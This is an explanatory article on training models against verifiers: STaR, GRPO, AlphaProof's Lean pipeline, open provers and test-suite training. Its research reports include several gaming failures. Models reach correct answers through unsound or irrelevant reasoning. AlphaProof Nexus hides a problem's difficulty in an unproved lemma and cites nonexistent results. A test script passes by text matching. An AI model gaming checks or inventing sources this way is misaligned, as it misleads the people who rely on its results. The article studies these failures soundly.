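Suppose a model has to prove two inequalities. The first, x² + y² ≥ 2xy, follows from the fact that (x − y)² is never negative. The second, a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca, needs the same step three times, once for each pair of variables. If the model gets each step right 5% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, its pass rate is 1 in 20 on the first problem and 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, on the second.

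The developer draws 100 samples for each problem. About five proofs of the two-letter inequality pass, and the chance of getting at least one proof of the three-letter inequality is 1.2%. The model trains on the five accepted proofs, and its success rate with the trick rises from 5% to 30%. Each sample is now six times as likely to prove the two-letter inequality, but 6³, or 216, times as likely to prove the three-letter one. The pass rate on the three-letter inequality is now 2.7%, so another 100 samples have a 94% chance of including a proof. The original model would need about 22,000 samples for the same chance. Once the model has proved the three-letter inequality, the developer can add that proof to the training data to help the model with harder problems.

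STaR's arithmetic results look much like this. Without hints, the model stayed poor at adding numbers of a given length until it was good at adding numbers one digit shorter.

This works only if the problems are close enough together. If the three-letter inequality needed an unrelated trick that the model never wrote, training on the two-letter one would not help. Polu and colleagues wrote 327 competition-style statements in Lean by hand to provide intermediate steps towards miniF2F, but the system proved only 100 of them. They took this as a sign that there were too few problems between the easy and the hard ones.

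Repeated training on generated data did not cause model collapse in a run that used only statements from Mathlib. By the end, more than 90% of the training data came from the model, yet the number of training statements it could prove had risen from 17,390 to 19,476. Lean had checked the generated proofs, the human proofs stayed in the training data, and each round started from the same base model. Any of these could have helped prevent collapse, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

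### Reinforcement learning as the continuous version

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) runs the same loop in much smaller steps. The developer samples several answers to each problem in a small batch, checks them, adjusts the model slightly and goes on to the next batch, rather than building a whole dataset before retraining. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. RLVR has since become the standard method for training reasoning models, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026).

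Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a policy gradient, a basic method in reinforcement learning. A policy gradient adjusts the model's parameters to make each sample more likely, in proportion to its reward. STaR gives accepted reasoning a reward of 1 and rejected reasoning a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from rejected reasoning.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also uses the failures. DeepSeek introduced it with DeepSeekMath and later applied it on a larger scale to DeepSeek-R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and the verifier gives them rewards r_1 to r_G. The strength of the push for answer i is its advantage:

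A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. An answer with a reward above the group average has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, while an answer below the average becomes less likely. Older methods train another large model to predict the average reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

In the sorting example, three of the eight programs pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each working program therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29, and each faulty one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other groups of eight give different values:

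| Programs that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The rarer result has a stronger effect on training, which is consistent with it carrying more information. When all eight results agree, the standard deviation is zero, so programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that most answers to hard problems score 0, so the results for these problems often nearly all agree. GRPO has no equivalent of STaR's hints, so it needs problems that the model sometimes solves.

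The full method, as Yang and colleagues describe it, also limits how far one update can change the probability of a token and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version. Researchers have since questioned some details. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias that can favor longer answers. Researchers also disagree on the larger question of whether RLVR gives a model abilities that its base model lacked.

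### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In STaR and in most RLVR, the verifier checks only the final answer. GRPO then gives every token of an accepted solution the same positive advantage, including those in any mistaken step. Lean largely avoids this problem because it checks each step of a proof.

From the start, Zelikman and colleagues found that a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. On a question with five choices, a model that guesses will be right 20% of the time. Sampling more varied answers at a higher temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common) produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In arithmetic, the working these models wrote out eventually became meaningless.

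One could hope that bad reasoning washes out over many samples. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that it does under certain conditions. Let c be the share of samples with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. For large groups whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are:

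- correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ
- incorrect reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

If α is larger than β, training favors correct reasoning on average, even though the verifier doesn't check the reasoning. For example, with invented values of c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, correct reasoning has an average advantage of about +1.00 and incorrect reasoning about −0.43. But roughly a third of the accepted answers come from incorrect reasoning, and they get the same +1.20 advantage as accepted answers from correct reasoning.

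The theorem requires α to be larger than β, and memorization can break that assumption. If a model has memorized the answer to a problem, it can write almost any reasoning and still give the correct answer. Then α and β are nearly equal, and the reward hardly favors sound reasoning.

There is some evidence that this happens. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after training with rewards for correct final answers. They sorted its unsound solutions into six types:

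- generalizing from a few cases
- making an error that happens not to affect the answer
- skipping a necessary condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero
- assuming something unproven that turns out to be true
- getting the right number by coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4
- jumping to the correct result with no derivation, which they call a "miracle step"

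They then made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had made a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types. They think memorization probably contributes, though they say the link is only a correlation.

How often correct answers come from unsound reasoning depends heavily on the model and the questions. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had come from unsound reasoning, and gave them to stronger models. Unsound reasoning produced 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those rates are probably much higher than normal, since the researchers chose the questions for this fault. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and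 Gemini 3.1 Pro) on very hard physics questions not selected this way. Of 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained an error in the reasoning. In the olympiad solutions that people annotated for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), logical fallacies and guessing made up most of the flawed reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can also be irrelevant to its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR on 40 tasks. They measured the importance of its reasoning by cutting it short at different points and seeing how much the probability of the model's answer changed. Importance fell on 19 tasks and ended up close to zero on 18, which suggests that the model had settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning. They also removed the answer from the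 reasoning and asked another model to recover it, which became harder on 17 tasks after training. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, perhaps because only those tasks required reasoning.

The reasoning can be rewarded as well. Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the reward and got more useful reasoning with no loss of accuracy. A small amount of training on good worked solutions before RLVR also helped. Mang and colleagues trained a model to grade whole solutions against a list of criteria for each problem. Using its grades as the reward cut miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50, although harmless errors rose from 67 to 118 as the solutions became more detailed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, so this approach lacks some of the independence that made a simple answer check attractive.

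### What training does to confidence

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't encourage this, because confident and hesitant wrong answers both score 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse. They had the model state its confidence and subtracted a Brier score from the reward. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but 0.01 at 10%. The change improved calibration, and they proved that the combined reward favors answers that are accurate and well calibrated.

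Later findings about RLVR are mostly similar. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is perfect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports errors above 0.3 in all the models it covers, mainly from overconfidence, and finds that RLVR increases it.

The evidence that STaR makes models overconfident is mixed. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that training only on successes has this effect because the model never learns what its failures look like. In their experiments, STaR raised the calibration error of Qwen-3-4B from 0.093 to 0.273, barely changed it for three Llama-3 models, and lowered it slightly for Qwen-3-8B, from 0.196 to 0.179. Their alternative keeps the rejected solutions, which STaR discards, and trains the model to answer "no" when asked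 whether they are correct. This gave lower calibration errors than STaR on the four larger models but higher errors on the two smallest. For Qwen-3-1.7B, the error rose to 0.297, compared with 0.124 under STaR and 0.101 before any training.

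## Proof checkers: AlphaProof from start to finish

Lean's step-by-step checks keep lucky guesses out of the training data, but Lean accepts only statements and proofs in its own language, which few people write. Training on Lean's feedback therefore requires a large supply of formal statements and a model that can already write some Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had both. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof in enough detail to separate what people supplied from what the system found.

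### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a statement in Lean, followed by a two-line proof:

```lean
theorem and_flip : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  simp [h]
```

The statement is that for any two propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. Lean displays this as a goal, which is a statement that still needs a proof. The next two lines are tactics, which are small programs that change the goal. The first takes two arbitrary propositions, assumes "P and Q", and names that assumption h. Lean then displays the shorter goal "Q and P" and lists h as available. The second tactic simplifies the goal using h, which leaves nothing to prove.

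Behind the scenes, the tactics build a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A person can also write the proof term directly:

fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩

This is a function that takes a proof of P (hp) and a proof of Q (hq) and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel checks that the function has the type the statement requires. If the function ended with ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, it would have a proof of P where a proof of Q is required, and the kernel would reject it. A tactic can build a term by any method, even a faulty one, because the kernel checks the finished term.

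Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which closes any goal without proving it, so that people can work on one part of a proof at a time. AlphaProof's version of Lean rejects any tactic that relies on "sorry". After a search succeeds, a separate check runs the complete file through standard Lean and confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

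AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. Given the current goal and assumptions, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The researchers first pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematical text, going through the material roughly 50 times. They left out all Lean code, which kept formal proofs of the test problems out of the training data.

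They then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 pairs extracted from Mathlib's human-written proofs. Each pair contained a Lean state (the goals and assumptions at one point in a proof) and the tactic that a person used there. The network learned to imitate these tactics and to estimate how many steps remained in the proof, a number that can be counted directly in finished proofs.

The tactics in these pairs total only about 5 million tokens, and fine-tuning took about 10 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). That is less than 0.01% of the computing power the later training stages used. But without this stage, the network would almost never have written a valid tactic. Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt AlphaProof's design with open data in *NanoProof* and kept a supervised stage for this reason.

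### Auto-formalization

AlphaProof's training method comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Every chess game starts from the same position, and playing from there supplies new positions to learn from. Mathematics has no such starting point, so a prover needs a large and varied collection of statements. People have written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so one way to get these statements is auto-formalization, the machine translation of such problems into a formal language.

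The researchers built their translator by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's general language models. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used those 50 explanations as a guide for explaining other translations, which brought the training set to about 7,000 examples.

The researchers then trained the translator in a loop like STaR. It repeatedly translated problems that experts had already translated, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new statement was equivalent to the expert's. Whenever AlphaProof succeeded, the researchers added the translation and its reasoning to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. As well as proofs, Lean could therefore check translations, but only of problems that an expert had already translated.

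The translator still made many mistakes. A panel of about three Lean experts checked one translation for each of 50 representative Olympiad problems and judged 60% of the translations correct. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. For 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the rate was 64%.

The system translated each problem many times to raise the chance that at least one version was correct, turning about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. For problems that require an answer, such as "find all n", it inserted a plausible answer to make a definite statement. Translation took about 100,000 TPU days over the course of the project, more than the main reinforcement learning that followed.

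### Why a mistranslated statement is still a valid training problem

At these error rates, many of the 80 million statements probably differ in meaning from the originals. Hubert and colleagues used them anyway, because the prover can try to prove or disprove any well-formed Lean statement.

Suppose a textbook asks students to show that subtracting b from a and then adding b gives a. The translator writes this in Lean as "for all natural numbers a and b, a − b + b = a". This statement is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. With a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5, not 3. AlphaProof can disprove the statement with this counterexample, and the kernel will accept the disproof.

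The training data from this attempt contain no error. The network learns that trying a = 3 and b = 5 leads to a valid disproof of this statement, which is true regardless of what the textbook problem was. By contrast, if STaR had a wrong answer key, its verifier would reward reasoning that led to the wrong answer. A mistranslation into Lean changes the question, but the kernel still correctly checks proofs about the new one.

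Mistranslation can still produce poor training problems. If the translator adds contradictory assumptions, the prover can prove anything from them, and practice at this probably helps little with well-posed problems. Other errors make a statement trivial, or so hard that attempts to prove it are wasted.

A prover that can't disprove statements may keep trying to prove false ones. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of the unsolved statements from an earlier open dataset and found that more than 80% were mistranslations. They added negated statements to their own training data so the model would also learn from false statements.

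Mistranslation matters much more when the aim is to solve a particular problem, because a proof of the wrong statement doesn't count. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to translate 492 open questions about integer sequences into Lean. Before attempting each question, their system had to prove that the Lean definition produced the first few known terms of the sequence. They still reviewed the results by hand and counted only the 44 proofs whose statements correctly translated questions nobody had answered before.

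### The main reinforcement learning loop

The main training took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. A program called the matchmaker hands out problems, many copies of the prover search for proofs, and a central learner updates the network with the proofs they find.

The prover receives a reward of −1 for each tactic in a proof, so a ten-tactic proof that never splits the goal scores −10. Some tactics, such as induction, split a goal into several smaller ones that all need proofs, and the score then counts only the longest branch. If one tactic splits a goal into two parts that need 2 and 6 more tactics, the score is −7. If the parts need 4 each, it is −5, although both proofs contain nine tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule over adding up all the tactics because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

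The reward affects the network indirectly. The learner discards failed attempts, as STaR does, and trains the network to suggest the tactics used in successful proofs and to predict the score from each state. Those predictions steer later searches towards shorter proofs, which then become training data.

Each search builds a tree with a Lean state at every node and a tactic on every branch. It repeats three phases:

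1. Start from the original statement and follow the most promising tactic at each state, until the path reaches a state that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Sample several tactics from the network and run them in Lean. Discard any that fail, and merge any that lead to the same state.
3. Take the network's estimate of the remaining proof length and use it to update the estimates for the states along the path.

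In the first phase, the search picks the tactic a that has the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Here s is the current state, a is a tactic, and Q(s,a) is higher when the proof seems closer to completion. If T steps seem to remain, Q equals γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor below 1. π(a|s) is the network's probability for the tactic, and the temperature τ adjusts how strongly the search relies on it. N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the tactic, N(s) is the total for all tactics at that state, and c(s) controls how much the search explores.

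For example, suppose the search has tried tactic A eight times and tactic B once, and both c and τ are 1. A has a Q of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, so its value is 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7. B has a Q of 0.45 and a probability of 0.3, so its value is 0.45 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.9. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher Q and probability, because it has tried B only once.

When a tactic splits a goal, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, which makes it favor the part that looks hardest. The proof needs every part, so work on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible. AlphaProof also keeps a single tree for the whole attempt. It has no opponent, so unlike a chess program it never has to commit to a move and can return to any earlier state.

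For each attempt, the matchmaker randomly assigns the prover to prove or disprove the statement. If the task is to disprove it, Lean replaces the goal with its negation, so the kernel can check a disproof like any other proof. False statements can therefore contribute training data without anyone first identifying them as false.

The matchmaker also prioritizes problems that are new, that the prover has tried only a few times, or that the prover has recently solved in some attempts but not others. It lowers the priority of problems that the prover keeps failing or has solved many times in a row, and it never reassigns a statement that has been disproved. These priorities fit the earlier calculation that a verdict carries the most information when success and failure are about equally likely. Problems with recent failures also get a larger search budget, up to a limit.

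Each training batch drew 90% of its material from the prover's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from Mathlib. As training continued, the system proved or disproved most of its dataset and needed less search on new problems. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. This is stronger evidence for repeated training than OpenAI's result on miniF2F, where extra sampling did about as well as repeated training.

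### Test-time reinforcement learning

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof trains further on related problems, a method that Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning.

First, Gemini writes variants of the target in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalizations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. Its prompts draw on 791 curated pairs of a problem and its variant. A separate program makes systematic changes to the target's assumptions and conclusion. The system then builds more variants from the promising ones for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands for each target.

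Next, a copy of the trained prover goes through the same reinforcement learning loop with these variants and the target. Many variants may be false, but the prover can disprove those. Training on the target stops as soon as the prover solves it.

Variants can fill the gap between problems the prover can solve and one it can't, as the two-letter inequality did for the three-letter one in the earlier example. People don't need to write these intermediate problems one by one, though Gemini still relies on the 791 examples and its own training to propose useful ones.

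### Results and the 2024 Olympiad

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of competition problems that experts had formalized by hand. The first was a corrected version of miniF2F. The second was their own formal-imo benchmark, which contains 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry. The third was 189 Putnam problems from PutnamBench that they had kept out of training.

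| Computing power per problem | miniF2F test | formal-imo | PutnamBench test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long raised the scores on the two harder benchmarks by about 11 points. Test-time training then added another 15 to 17 points, but used up to 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search. Even with the most compute, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems in formal-imo, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra.

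The pretraining text may have included ordinary-language discussions of old competition problems. The researchers filtered the translated dataset to remove problems that closely resembled the test problems, but they could not rule out that the network had learned ideas from published solutions.

The 2024 Olympiad avoided this problem because the researchers froze the trained system before the questions came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though they could not translate one combinatorics problem on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof solved.

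Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. For each one, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers, which always included the correct one. AlphaProof then tried to refute the wrong ones, spending up to ten minutes on each. Its training on disproofs helped it eliminate 99% of them for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but it eliminated only 7% for problem 6.

AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, each after two to three days of test-time training. These included problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal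 standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that 58 of the 609 contestants reached the gold threshold, and that students have only two sessions of four and a half hours.

These results were a breakthrough at the time, but newer provers have since solved every problem on some of the same benchmarks.

### What people supplied and what search supplied

The next table compares the human input at each stage with what came from search and Lean's verdicts.

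| Stage | From people | From search and Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | About 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib | Nothing |
| Auto-formalization | About 1 million problems and 2,500 expert translations | Proofs that new translations matched the experts' versions |
| Main training | About 3,500 hand-formalized problems, and Mathlib for 10% of each batch | Proofs and disproofs for the other 90% |
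| Test-time training | The target problem and 791 example pairs for writing variants | Proofs and disproofs of variants, and the proof of the target |

The 3,500 hand-formalized problems include those that experts translated to train the translation model, so the two figures overlap. The 80 million statements combine human and machine work. Gemini wrote them, but it had learned from human text and was translating problems that people had posed.

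Search and Lean contributed most clearly by determining which of the translated statements were true and finding proofs of them. AlphaProof received no Lean proofs or even correct true-or-false labels for these statements. It also found its three Olympiad proofs itself, since the questions were new and it received only the formal statements and Gemini's guesses at the answers.

But the proofs use tools made by humans. AlphaProof could use any theorem or tactic in Mathlib, along with about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics that the researchers added. They note that competition problems stay within a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research mathematics often requires new ones. AlphaProof could find new proofs using existing mathematics, but nothing in its training required it to invent a useful definition.

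Each source's share of a training batch doesn't measure how much it contributed to the prover's final ability. Even if 90% of the later training data came from the prover's own proofs, the prover could find those proofs only because the first two stages had taught it to write plausible tactics. The human data also contained far more general mathematics and code than formal proofs. The 5 million tokens of Mathlib tactics amount to less than 0.002% of the pretraining text.

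### Open provers

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaProof's code or training data, but other groups have built provers that anyone can inspect. NanoProof is the closest to AlphaProof, with a similar search, reward and matchmaker. Kripner and Straka pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then fine-tuned it on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. For reinforcement learning, they used about 97,000 statements from an existing auto-formalized dataset. With 16 attempts per problem, NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test, using less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. This shows that the basic method works with much less computing power, but NanoProof can't yet handle Olympiad or Putnam problems, which may need AlphaProof's scale.

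Most other open provers write a whole proof at once instead of searching tactic by tactic. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) translated a large public collection of math problems into 1.64 million Lean statements. They trained two translation models with different styles, one on existing pairs of natural-language and formal statements and the other on translations by Anthropic's Claude. They used Lean to check that each statement was well formed, and another language model to judge whether it kept the original meaning.

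The researchers then ran eight rounds of expert iteration, with 16 attempts per statement in each round, and eventually had proofs of more than 800,000 statements. The resulting model solved 57.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier open model. In one round, checking the proofs in Lean took about 10 hours on 8,000 processors, while generating them took 6 hours on 64 AI chips.

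Goedel-Prover-V2 added a step in which the model receives Lean's error messages after a failed proof and tries to repair it. With 32 attempts, its 32-billion-parameter version solved 88.1% of miniF2F, or 90.4% with two rounds of repair. The researchers also extracted unfinished goals from failed proofs and used them as easier training problems. During reinforcement learning, they kept only problems with a pass rate above zero and no higher than 75%, a simple alternative to AlphaProof's matchmaker.

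These small models depend partly on larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 84.6% on miniF2F, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the smaller model was first trained on proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so part of its ability came from the larger model. The trend towards small provers has continued, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 86.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters.

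### Formal provers in late 2026

PutnamBench shows how quickly the field has moved. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark to Lean users in July 2024, existing systems could solve only one of its 640 Lean problems. By January 2026, the benchmark had grown to 672 problems and Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, had solved 668, according to the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). By the end of September, *Numina Fuse* (2026) listed five systems with a full score. Aleph Prover's complete run averaged about six hours and $74 per solved problem, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*.

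Open models are close behind. Mistral's Leanstral 1.5, released in July 2026, solves all of miniF2F and 587 of the PutnamBench problems, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*. Mistral built it from a general language model. As LeMagIT's *Leanstral 1.5* explains, the training data included other language models' attempts to prove theorems, and in reinforcement learning the model submitted proofs and revised them using Lean's error messages.

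Many PutnamBench problems are decades old and have published solutions, so new competitions are a better test of whether a system can find a proof itself. At the Putnam competition in December 2025, AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other 4 in the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that an open-source agent, Numina-Lean-Agent, also solved all 12.

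Researchers have since moved on to harder theorems. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects difficult results whose Lean statements need few definitions beyond Mathlib's. By November 2026, Axiom Math's prover had solved 264 of them, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had only recently proved. But lean-eval prefers problems with a published proof in ordinary language, so these successes may depend heavily on human text. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean also appeared in November 2026.

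The most capable systems have also moved away from AlphaProof's design. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues described AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes Lean proofs and can call AlphaProof to fill gaps. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The researchers then gave those nine problems to a much simpler agent, in which Gemini writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. This agent solved all nine, though the full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the simple agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

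This comparison slightly favors the full system, because it had already solved all nine problems, and the comparison didn't include AlphaProof's test-time training. Even so, a stronger general model with access to Lean's errors did what the specialized prover's search could not. General models like Gemini presumably learn from far more human text than AlphaProof's 300 billion tokens, so the human share of the input may have grown since AlphaProof.

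Lean remained essential in the newer system. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in its failed attempts, the system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the original question. Telling it not to do this didn't help. They also found attempts that relied on lemmas the system described as established results from the literature, when no such results existed. Lean accepted none of these attempts as finished proofs, because each still contained the "sorry" placeholder.

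## Unit tests, simulators and physical measurements

Checking one proof in Lean can settle a statement about every whole number, because the proof covers every case. Running a program gives its result on only one input, and a test suite covers only the inputs someone chose. But neither needs a formal statement of the problem, and laboratory measurements can settle questions that no proof can.

### One run of a program

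Running a Python program shows exactly what it does with a given input. Developers often reduce the result to a pass or a fail, but it can be useful training data without any verdict. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained partly on records of programs running. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of their local variables at each line.

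One of the team's examples is a function that sets y equal to a, then adds y × i to y for each i from 0 to b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 3, y starts at 1 in the record, stays at 1, and then rises to 2 and 6. Given the code, the model learns to predict each line that runs and the resulting values. The interpreter's output goes straight into the training data here, and the interpreter doesn't accept or reject anything.

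In tests on smaller models of 8 billion parameters, adding these records to the training data raised accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. A model can apparently learn what code does without getting better at repairing it. The SWE-bench Verified score rose to 22.1% when the training data also included records of an agent (a model that acts through commands) working on software projects. Those records included failed attempts, because the aim was to teach the model how the environment responds.

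### How a wrong program can pass

A specification for sorting covers every possible list, but a test suite checks a program on only a limited number of them, so an incorrect program can pass every test.

Suppose a program goes through a list twice, swapping any two neighbors that are in the wrong order. Two passes are enough to sort any list of up to three numbers, so the program passes all four tests from the earlier sorting example ([3, 1, 2], [10, 9], [5, 5, 1] and the empty list). But it turns [4, 3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3, 4]. The program is a false positive, a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, even though the interpreter ran all four tests correctly.

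A fifth test is more likely to catch the fault if its list is longer. Four different numbers can come in 24 orders, and the program sorts 18 of them correctly, so a random list of four would expose the fault a quarter of the time. With ten different numbers, the program correctly sorts 13,122 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, or about 0.4%, so almost any list of ten would expose it.

If a program fails on a fraction f of possible inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − f)^n. A fault that affects 1% of inputs therefore goes undetected in 100 random tests 37% of the time. A Lean proof that a sorting program correctly sorts every list would rule out such faults, but someone would have to state the claim formally and find the proof.

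### Training a code model on test suites

Public software projects already contain many tests. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, turned pull requests into 807,693 training environments for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. They started with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and narrowed them to about a million candidates that came with tests.

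For each candidate, an agent installed the project in an isolated container and wrote a script to run the tests. The script had to fail on the code before the human fix and pass on the code after it. If it didn't, the agent revised the script and tried again, which raised the success rate on a separate set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%.

A script can meet this condition without running the project's code. One script used a text-search tool to look for certain patterns in the source file, which would distinguish the old code from the new only by its wording. A model could pass by writing something that resembled the human fix, whether or not it worked, so the verdict would depend only on human text. Chen and colleagues used a language model to detect and reject such scripts. They also acknowledge that some of the remaining tests don't match the task descriptions.

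They then trained models in two ways. One was rejection sampling, in which a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted the tasks and the researchers kept 500,000 attempts that passed both the tests and a quality filter. Training an 80-billion-parameter model on these attempts raised its score from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. Some of this gain probably came from imitating a larger model rather than from the tests.

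The other method, reinforcement learning, avoids that problem because the model learns from its own attempts. With pass or fail as the reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Chen and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen's flagship model at the time, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. They report no score for that model without this training, so the result doesn't show how much the tests contributed.

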